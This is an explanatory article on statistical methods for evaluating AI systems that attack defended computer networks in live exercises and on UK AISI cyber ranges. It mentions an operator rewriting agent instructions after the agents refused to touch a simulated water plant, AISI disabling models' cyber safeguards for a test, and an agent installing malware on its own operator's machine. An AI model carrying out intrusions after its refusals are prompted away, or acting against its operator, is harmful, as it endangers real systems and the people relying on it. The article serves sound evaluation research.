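# Statistical designs for small numbers of live matches between AI attackers and human defenders

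## Live attacker–defender matches and why their results vary

In a live attacker–defender match, one side tries to break into a computer network while people on the other side watch the network and try to stop them. Armed forces, universities and security companies stage these matches as training, and by 2026 organisers were also bringing in AI systems, sometimes to attack and sometimes to defend. The results provide evidence on whether an AI system can break into a network that people are defending, which concerns AI developers and governments. Tests on undefended networks cannot settle this question, because an attack that works on them may fail when defenders are watching.

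Each live match occupies a team of skilled people for hours or days, so an assessor may get a dozen results where a test without people would yield hundreds. The results also vary widely, partly for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's capability.

### One match from start to finish

The contest takes place on a range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. From here on, a match is one attempt by one attacker against one defender team on one network, with a fixed start and end. A run is one execution of an AI attacker, whether or not anyone is defending. Practitioners often call the attackers the red team and the defenders the blue team.

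Before the match, the organisers restore the range to a saved state so that every attacker faces the same machines with the same weaknesses. They then give the AI attacker starting access, such as a bare connection to the outside of the network or an ordinary employee's login, which stands in for a stolen password. They also give it a goal that a referee can check, such as copying a marked file from a protected server. The attacker is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. The model uses that output to write its next command, and this repeats until the attacker reaches the goal or time runs out.

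The defender team has activity logs for each machine, software that flags suspicious behaviour, and control of the firewall. The rules limit how it can respond. For example, it may cut off one machine or reset a password, but it may not disconnect the whole network, because a real organisation would have to keep working. When the time limit (say, eight hours) expires, the referee checks whether the marked file left the network and records a yes or a no.

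An exercise in Tallinn in May 2026 roughly resembled such a match, but with people on both sides. The State of Maryland (2026) described how Estonian soldiers at several places in the city tried to get into simulated power and rail networks while American soldiers searched those networks for signs of them. *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise*, an account from the US military's media service, DVIDS, mentions "controlled objectives and outcomes". Such control suits training but makes the results unreliable as measurements, because if organisers steer how a match ends, the number of successful attacks partly reflects what they planned.

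### Three exercises of 2026

The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is a yearly American contest run by the University of Texas at San Antonio. In April 2026, ten student teams that had each won a regional contest spent two days defending a network against security professionals, some of whom directed AI agents (language models that act by themselves over many steps). According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the AI company Anthropic entered an eleventh defending team of up to 32 agents, which worked with little help from its staff and finished seventh. Each student team had eight members.

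One of the attackers, writing under the pseudonym Qweary (2026), reported in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that there were about thirty attackers and that the organisers assigned two to four of them to each defender team. At the regional contest, every attacker attacked every team. The scoring combined points for services that a team kept running with points for the attackers' accepted reports of what they had achieved. The team Qweary attacked earned fewer than 1,000 service points, the attackers' accepted reports came to more than 2,500 points, and the team placed sixth among the students.

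Two days of work by thirty professionals and eleven teams produced eleven matches, each with its own group of attackers. Two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team, and other people attacked the students. The AI team's seventh place therefore reflects Cowen and Anderson as well as the defending agents, and a single result cannot separate the two effects. The event provides even weaker evidence about AI attackers, because people directed the attacking agents.

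Crossed Swords is an offensive exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training body in Tallinn. *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) gave the dates of the 2026 edition as 2 to 6 November and its size as more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. The organisers brought in AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak technology, according to *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month, very probably Crossed Swords.

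It is clearer who faced whom in the previous year's exercise. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a presentation by the exercise's director and deputy director, lists two cyber headquarters, offensive units, and specialists who hunted for intruders and examined the traces they left. The two headquarters played fictional nations, according to the 175th Wing's *Maryland National Guard participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian partners* (2025). The public accounts of both years give the numbers of people and countries but no scores. Even with scores, there would have been only two command teams to compare, because the roughly 240 participants worked under two headquarters.

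In October 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies held a one-day exercise in its Standoff series. CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите* (2026) reported that the defenders were security teams from leading Russian companies. They spent eight hours investigating attacks by human hackers and by AI agents, and had to tell the two apart. According to Antipov's *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (2026), a team earned credit for correctly reconstructing an attack from the point of entry to the target, adjusted for the damage to a simulated business. Complete evidence counted for more after a leak of personal data, and speed counted for more after a disruption of equipment. An automated defender, MaxPatrol O2, worked on the same incidents, but the organisers released no comparable score for it. The scores measured how well people investigated, so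 the exercise does not provide a success rate for the AI attackers.

Larger events help less than their size suggests because they involve few teams. At Standoff 17, in the summer of 2026, defenders detected 551 incidents and attackers caused about 245 critical events, by Antipov's figures, but those 245 events came from 23 attacking teams. At NATO's defensive exercise Locked Shields in 2026, over 4,000 people from 41 nations formed 16 teams, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). A study of how those defender teams differ would therefore have a sample size of 16.

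### Where the variation comes from

An AI attacker may win one match and lose the next because of randomness in the attacker itself. A language model usually writes by drawing each small piece of text at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs from the same starting point soon diverge. At the April competition, one agent began installing malicious software on its own operator's machine. Another found a way into a newly installed program while its operator was out buying lunch, The Star reported. Neither event would necessarily have recurred if the organisers had rerun those hours.

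Teams differ greatly in skill. During the same competition, the attackers planted one piece of malware on every team's network. Qweary recalled that when it went off, nearly the whole scoreboard turned red, and the only team that stayed up had already found and removed the malware. Attacking teams vary just as much. In the ranking for Standoff 15, held in May 2025, the winners triggered 38 attacks and the twelfth-placed team triggered 11, according to Standoff's *A renowned international competition for cybersecurity experts* (2025).

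The malware episode pushed almost every team's results in the same direction, so the eleven scores were not independent. Anything that several matches share, whether a tool, a network or a group of attackers, can have this effect.

Networks vary too, sometimes in ways nobody would anticipate. Anthropic entered its model Claude as a defender in two American student competitions in early 2025, where it came 10th of 28 in an eight-hour qualifier and 6th of 9 in a sixteen-hour regional round. On one server in the regional round, every login set off an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled the model's working memory, so the software summarised that memory for a new copy of the model, which no longer had the task of logging in. A human would have ignored the animation. Claude might have placed higher on a network without that server. But it also had an advantage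 over the student teams, because it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

A team can also do well on one network and badly on another because its members know some systems better than others. Statisticians call this an interaction between team and network, meaning a difference in results that the team's general skill and the network's general difficulty don't explain.

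The remaining variation comes from conditions on the day. In the 2025 qualifier, Anthropic's researchers mistakenly gave Claude an outdated version of a tool, which hurt its result, and the attackers targeted it less aggressively than the human teams, which helped. The sizes of both effects are unknown. In the 2026 final, Qweary started a second copy of the AI system halfway through the first day because one copy could not keep up. That evening Anthropic flagged the account for a possible breach of its terms, then approved it again by morning. Qweary also rewrote the agents' instructions overnight, mainly because the agents had refused to touch a simulated water treatment plant, so the AI attacker was in effect a different system on the second day.

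Participants also learn during an exercise. At Crossed Swords 2025, Dall and Hladky had participants plan an operation first without AI and then with it. The participants had practice by the second attempt, so comparing the two attempts credits the AI with some of the improvement that came from practice.

### From a few matches to an estimate

Before drawing a conclusion from such results, an assessor must define the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. This is the exact number to be estimated, together with the attackers, defenders and networks it refers to. An example is "the probability that this AI system copies the marked file within eight hours, averaged over these six teams and these two networks", whereas "How good is the AI at hacking?" is too vague to be a target quantity.

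Results scatter around their average, and variance measures the scatter: it is the average squared distance from the mean. For a yes/no result, write 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and let $p$ be the probability of success. The mean is then $p$. A success lies $1-p$ above it and a failure lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the success rate is one half. Its square root, the standard deviation, is on the same scale as the results.

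The observed success rate varies by chance from one set of matches to another. Its standard error is its standard deviation over imagined repeats of the whole trial. For $n$ independent matches with success probability $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Twelve matches at $p = 0.5$ give $\sqrt{0.25/12}$, or about 0.144. Halving the standard error requires four times as many matches, 48 in this case, which is the main reason these trials are expensive.

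A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The simplest method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If an attacker wins six of twelve matches, this gives an interval of 22% to 78%. The method is crude for so few matches, but the width is about right, and it is large enough that the attacker's true win rate might be one in four or three in four.

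These calculations assume that the matches are independent and that we know how the teams were selected. In a random sample, chance alone decides who is selected, and each member of the population has a known probability of selection. Live exercises rarely use random samples. The ten student teams of April 2026 were regional champions, so we can infer little from their results about the average student team, and even less about the staff who defend a hospital's network at night.

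A claim about these six teams is therefore less uncertain than a claim about teams like them. If the assessor wants to know only about the six teams that took part, their particular strengths are part of what is being estimated, and the only uncertainty comes from luck in individual matches. A claim about similar teams must also account for the chance that six others would have performed differently. It also requires an argument about which population the six resemble, since they were not drawn at random from one.

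### A hypothetical trial

A made-up trial illustrates this difference with numbers and supplies most of the worked examples that follow. The trial has two AI attackers, A and B, six defender teams and two networks. Each match lasts eight hours and has a yes-or-no outcome. If each attacker meets each team once on each network, each attacker plays twelve matches and each team plays four, for a total of 32 hours per team.

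For either attacker, the variance of a single result has four components:

- 0.04 from differences between teams
- 0.03 from differences between networks
- 0.02 from the team-by-network interaction
- 0.16 from the remainder, which takes in the attacker's randomness and conditions on the day

These invented values sum to 0.25, the variance of a yes/no result at a success rate of one half. No exercise has measured the real values, which could be quite different.

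The first three components add up to 0.09, which is the variance in the attacker's chance of success across pairings of team and network. The square root of 0.09 is 0.3, so a typical pairing lies 30 percentage points from the average. For example, the attacker could have an 80% chance in half of the pairings and a 20% chance in the other half. Luck within each pairing would then contribute $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, which is the rest of the variance.

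Suppose A wins six of its twelve matches. The estimate is 50% whichever quantity the trial is meant to estimate, but the uncertainty depends on which components of variance count as luck. Each of those components is divided by the number of separate teams, networks, pairings or matches over which the trial averages it.

| A's success rate against | Variance of the estimate | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
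|---|---|---|---|
| these six teams on these two networks | 0.16/12 = 0.013 | 0.115 | 27% to 73% |
| teams like these, on these two networks | 0.04/6 + 0.02/12 + 0.16/12 = 0.022 | 0.147 | 21% to 79% |
| teams like these, on networks like these | 0.04/6 + 0.03/2 + 0.02/12 + 0.16/12 = 0.037 | 0.191 | 12% to 88% |

For the same twelve matches, the standard error is about two-thirds larger for the broadest claim than for the narrowest. Most of the increase comes from the networks, because the trial averages over only two of them. The simple formula for independent matches gave a standard error of 0.144, which is too large for a claim about these teams on these networks and too small for a claim about teams and networks in general.

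Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes the four components are known. An assessor with real results would have to estimate them from the same matches. With two networks, the assessor would have only one difference from which to estimate how much networks vary.

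## Measuring the outcome of a match and putting an interval on a success rate

In the hypothetical trial, the referee records a single yes or no after both sides have worked for eight hours. The referee could also record how far the attacker got, how long it took to reach the goal, or how long the defenders took to notice the attacker. This extra detail can reduce the number of matches an assessor needs, provided that it reflects the ability the trial is meant to measure.

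### Success or progress

Suppose that a progress score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the attacker reaches the goal whenever its score passes a fixed threshold. An analyst who sees the scores from $n$ matches can estimate $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. An analyst who sees only the successes has to work back from the success rate $p$ to $\mu$. When $\mu$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, $p$ rises by $\varphi(z)\,\delta/\sigma$, where $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve with area $p$ beyond it and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve there. The variance of this second estimate is therefore

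$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}.$$

The second fraction is the number of yes/no matches that carry as much information as one scored match. It is 1.6 at a success rate of 50%, 2.9 at 10% and 8.4 at 2%, so scoring progress helps most with attackers that rarely win.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, records both kinds of outcome on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network and has no defenders. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must steal data from a protected internal database, and the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

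In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had ten full-length runs and finished none, so the yes/no outcome doesn't distinguish between them. Opus 4.6 got further on average, completing 16 steps, second only to Mythos Preview's 22. But AISI published only the average, lowest and highest step counts for each model, which isn't enough to compute a standard error.

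Step counts can mislead when steps differ in difficulty. AISI described its ranges in July 2026 as "sequential attack chains", so one hard step can block an attacker from showing what it could do later. On Cooling Tower, a range built to test attacks on industrial control equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, and AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. An assessor can guard against this by reporting where runs stop as well as the average step count. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a 2025 talk, covers checkpoint scoring and automatic graders that look for common sticking points.

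Two very different attackers can also have the same average. An attacker that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and fails at the first step in the others, but only the second ever steals the data.

The sample size is the number of runs, even when each run is scored on 32 steps, because an attacker that fails at step 12 has usually lost steps 13 to 32 as well. Mythos Preview completed about 220 of a possible 320 steps over its ten runs. Treating those steps as 320 independent results would give an interval of 64% to 74%, which is far too narrow for a sample of ten.

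Another problem with partial credit is that someone has to choose the weights, and the choice can change which attacker scores higher. Suppose attacker A's twelve matches end with two failures to get in, four footholds on an internal machine and six copied files, while attacker B's twelve end with nine footholds and three copied files. If a copied file is worth 1 point and a foothold half a point, A averages 0.67 and B 0.63. If a foothold is worth 0.7, B leads by 0.78 to 0.73. B leads whenever a foothold is worth more than 0.6, and the assessor cannot determine from the match results whether it should be. For a claim about whether an AI system can complete an intrusion, the yes/no result should stay the main outcome, with progress as supporting evidence.

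### Time to goal, and matches that end too soon

Time to goal distinguishes an attacker that copies the file after two hours from one that needs seven and so leaves defenders more time. Some matches reach the eight-hour limit before the attacker copies the file. The referee then knows only that the attacker would have needed more than eight hours, and statisticians call such a time censored.

Dropping the censored matches would leave only the quick ones and make the attacker look faster than it is. Entering eight hours for each of them also makes the attacker look too fast, since the true times are longer. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that grew up around medical studies in which some patients outlive the study, instead uses every match for as long as it lasted. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the probability that the attacker is still short of its goal at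 time $t$:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $t_i$ are the times at which successes occurred, $d_i$ is the number of successes at that time and $n_i$ is the number of matches still running just before it.

Suppose A reaches the goal in six of twelve matches, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours. Five matches run for the full eight hours without success, and a power cut stops the last one after four and a half. All twelve matches are running at the two-hour mark, so the first success multiplies the probability by 11/12. By the five-hour mark three matches have ended in success and one has stopped because of the power cut, which leaves eight, so that success multiplies it by 7/8. The whole product is

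$$\tfrac{11}{12}\times\tfrac{10}{11}\times\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{6}{7}\times\tfrac{5}{6}=0.47,$$

which puts A's chance of success within eight hours at 53%. Counting the interrupted match as a failure would give 50%, and discarding it would give 55%.

The method assumes that the interruption was unrelated to how the attack was going. A power cut meets this assumption. The assumption fails if the referee stops a match because the attacker has crashed half the network, since attackers who crash networks may be unusually close to winning or unusually clumsy. In a real evaluation on a newer AISI range called Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed eleven runs when an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

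The clock can count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, instead of hours. AISI stops each full-length run on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens. It found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so the model's unfinished runs are censored at 100 million tokens, and its success rate applies only within that limit. Some older models had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million. Beyond 10 million, AISI averages fewer runs for those models, so a curve can jump there just because the set of runs has changed. A Kaplan–Meier curve would avoid this jump by counting the shorter runs until they stop.

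How much do the times add to a simple count of successes? If the attacker has the same chance of breaking through in every minute, the information from times divided by the information from counts is

$$\frac{p^2}{(1-p)\,[\ln(1-p)]^2},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success before the time limit. At $p=0.5$ the ratio is 1.04, so recording times in twelve matches is worth about half an extra match. At 90% it is 1.5, and at 99% it is 4.6. Real attacks don't have a constant chance of success, since the early steps take time, but the pattern makes sense: a censored match provides little detail, so times matter most when the attacker nearly always wins.

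Time to detection measures the defenders as much as the attacker. An attacker that does almost nothing can stay hidden for eight hours, so a long time to detection is evidence of skill only if the attacker also made progress toward its goal. If the match ends when the file leaves the network, a fast attacker leaves the defenders less time to notice it. An analysis that treats these matches as ordinary censored observations estimates when defenders would have caught an attacker that kept going after it had won. It is more useful to report, at each hour, the share of matches in which detection came first, the share in which the goal came first, and the share in which neither had happened.

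### Intervals for a small count

For the yes/no outcome, the number of successes in $n$ independent matches, each with success probability $p$, follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly $k$ successes is $\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ matches succeed.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes from trying every possible value of $p$ and discarding those that make the observed count too surprising. For $x$ successes, the lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

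$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

For three successes in ten matches, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. The lower limit is the true success rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. With no successes in $n$ matches, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1-0.025^{1/n}$, which is 31% for ten matches.

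The interval lies entirely above the true success rate only when the number of successes is so high that the chance of getting at least that many was below 2.5%. This happens at most 2.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, the interval lies entirely below the true rate at most 2.5% of the time, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, the tail probabilities rarely equal exactly 2.5%, and the actual coverage is usually above 95%.

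The Wilson interval takes a different route. It keeps every $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$, computing the standard error from the candidate $p$ rather than from $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z=1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the trial, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior after $x$ successes in $n$ matches is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+x$ and $1+n-x$. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the middle 95% of that distribution. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends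 the same calculation to outcomes with partial credit.

They also suggested using results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one. This requires fewer runs if the two versions perform alike, but it biases the estimate downward if the new version is much better, which is often what an assessor wants to find out.

| Successes | Normal | Exact | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
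| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | −5% to 45% | 3% to 56% | 6% to 51% | 6% to 52% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 75% to 100% |

The normal column takes 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For six wins in twelve, this gives almost the same interval as the exact method, 21% to 79%. The normal method becomes unreliable when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. Two wins in ten give a negative lower limit, and ten losses in ten give an interval of zero width, which would mean that the attacker could never win. An attacker with a true success rate of 10% loses all ten matches 35% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Across all possible results of ten matches, the nominal 95% interval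 covers a true rate of 10% only 65% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often each method's interval contains the true success rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. At 100 results, the 95% normal interval still contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed results, also did badly. If an attacker loses all ten matches, for example, every resample contains ten losses, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% even in small samples.

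The normal interval performed even worse in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduced the evalstats software package. Arawjo simulated twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, so extreme rates carried more weight than in the earlier study. With 15 results, the normal interval contained the true rate 69.1% of the time, the Wilson interval 95.6% and the exact interval 98.6%. Arawjo recommended the Wilson interval for pass/fail results with 10 to 100 observations. Bowyer and colleagues recommended either the Wilson or the Beta interval and considered the exact interval too wide.

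That advice suits routine comparisons of models, where an interval whose coverage is right on average is good enough. But a claim that an attacker rarely succeeds concerns low rates, where the Wilson interval can cover the true rate less than 95% of the time. Suppose the true rate is 1.7% and the trial has ten matches. Even one success gives a Wilson interval that starts at 1.8%, so the interval covers the true rate only when the attacker loses every match, which happens 84% of the time. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, and in Arawjo's simulations the interval was only about 10% wider on average. That guarantee is worth the extra width for safety claims based on a dozen matches.

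The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. Arawjo chose that minimum partly because around that size it becomes hard to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. The exact interval needs no minimum because its guarantee holds for any number of independent matches, but with very few matches it is too wide to be very useful.

### Ten runs on The Last Ones

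AISI's tests in spring 2026 typically used ten runs per model. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, which gives an exact interval of 7% to 65%. Weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10, which gives 3% to 56%. On these counts, it would be almost as reasonable to write that GPT-5.5 was ahead as that Mythos Preview was. With uniform priors, the probability that Mythos Preview had the higher true success rate is 68%.

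In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, without explaining the change. One more success erased the lead over the first version of Mythos Preview.

According to the same post, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a newer saved version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 runs, for an exact interval of 26% to 88%. This is twice GPT-5.5's revised count, but the two intervals overlap heavily, and Hariri and colleagues advised against declaring a winner when intervals overlap. Their rule is stricter than necessary, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is clear. An interval on the difference itself is better. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates, puts the later checkpoint between 12 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 and 60 points ahead.

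By Fisher's exact test, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur 37% of the time if the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs. Bowyer and colleagues found this test too conservative in small samples and preferred the Bayesian calculation, which gives the later checkpoint a 90% probability of having the higher rate. With the original 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, that probability would have been 96%, so a single run determines whether the result meets a 95% threshold.

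The evidence that Mythos Preview itself improved is somewhat stronger. Its counts of 3 and 6 give the same 90%, but the later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

All these intervals reflect chance variation between runs on one network with one token budget. They assume the runs are independent, which is harder to justify when the same people face the attacker repeatedly. Because The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

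In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run on a harder range, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), so the exact lower limit on its success rate is 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, which had one interrupted run, the limit is 72% if that run is left out and 62% if it counts as a failure.

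A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Even if it made only three attempts, the exact upper limit on its success rate would be 71%, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's lower limit. A dozen runs can therefore rank two models when the gap is this large, but they can't rank the two Astra models, because both won every completed run. Separating them would take a harder range or a finer measure, such as time to goal.

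## Repeated attack runs against one defender team or one network

All the intervals for The Last Ones and Zero Energy treat each run as an independent result. Reruns cost little once a network exists. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there cost $168, which puts twelve runs at roughly $2,000. An assessor could afford hundreds more, but their value depends on whether the claim is about that one network or about networks in general.

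### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) named this problem pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It is the error of treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units.

The central example is an experiment on whether maple leaves rot at different rates at two depths in a lake. The experimenter sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot one metre down and eight at a single spot ten metres down, then measures how much has decomposed after a month. A statistical test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. When an assessor reruns an AI attacker against one network or defender team, that network or team corresponds to the spot, and each run corresponds to a bag of leaves.

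Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found the error in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Even the statistician Ronald Fisher made it in 1923, when he tested the effect of manure spread on only one half of a field.

Collecting more measurements makes the error worse. Hurlbert imagined a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other, and a herbicide harmless to them. If the experimenter sprays one half and takes three samples from each, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect of the herbicide 6% of the time. With thirty samples from each half, the rate rises to 16%, and with enough samples it approaches 100%. The test detects a real difference between the halves that the herbicide didn't cause.

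The same thing happens in the hypothetical trial, where attacker A's chance of success is 80% in half of the pairings of team and network and 20% in the other half. If an assessor picks one pairing at random and runs A against it twelve times, the exact 95% interval from those runs has only a 44% chance of containing A's true average of 50%.

Repeated runs can also produce false differences between attackers. Suppose A and B are equally good in every pairing, and the assessor runs A twelve times in one randomly chosen pairing and B twelve times in another. Fisher's exact test at the 5% level then finds a significant difference in 41% of such trials. With a hundred runs each, the figure rises to about half.

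### How much a rerun is worth

Let each result have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two runs in the same group have correlation $\rho$. This is the intraclass correlation, and here a group means the runs against one team on one network. The average of $m$ runs in a group has variance

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

Inside the first bracket, $m\sigma^2$ is the sum of the runs' variances. The other term is the sum of the covariances, which are $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of runs. If the runs were independent, the variance of the mean would be $\sigma^2/m$. The extra factor, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent matches that would provide as much information. The same factor applies to several groups of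 equal size.

In the hypothetical trial, two runs against the same team on the same network share the variance from the team (0.04), the network (0.03) and their interaction (0.02). That is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, so the correlation $\rho$ is 0.36. Twelve such runs have a design effect of $1+11\times0.36=4.96$ and are equivalent to $12/4.96$, or about 2.4, independent matches. As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$, which is about 2.8. Reruns average out the attacker's randomness and the conditions on the day, but not the effects of the team and the network, which stay the same in every run.

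The standard error is 0.32 for twelve runs against one team on one network, compared with 0.19 for twelve matches spread over six teams and two networks. An analyst who treated the twelve repeated runs as independent would report 0.14 instead of 0.32.

The correlation also depends on the claim, because a shared team or network adds to it only if the claim covers other teams or networks too.

| Claim about A's success rate against | Correlation between reruns | Worth of 12 reruns, in independent matches | Limit for any number of reruns |
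|---|---|---|---|
| this team on this network | 0 | 12 | none |
| teams like this one, on this network | 0.06/0.22 = 0.27 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| teams like this one, on networks like this one | 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Researchers have measured this correlation for AI systems on simpler tasks, and most of the values are higher than 0.36. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of problems that require tools and several steps of reasoning. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. With correlations in that range, 64 runs of one question provide as much information as single runs of 1.3 to 3.2 independent questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems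 and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

None of these tasks had an opponent. A defender team that responds differently each time would add variation between runs and lower the correlation, so 0.36 is not implausible for live matches, but it is still a guess.

Treating repeated runs as independent is an easy mistake to make, even for people who study it. Mustahsan and colleagues recommended one formula for the standard error that does this by dividing by the total number of runs. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the result is too small by a factor of 5.7 for a claim about new questions. A later formula in the same paper separates the two sources of variance correctly.

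### Twelve successes on Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network had no planted way in, so the attackers had to find their own route.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs were faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's eleven. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke in, might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

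Other conditions besides the disabled safeguards also favoured the attackers. The range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI judged that they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. However, they had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

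The exact lower limit of 74% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate applies to this range as AISI configured it, including the lack of defenders and the setup error. Fifty successes in fifty runs would raise the limit to 93%.

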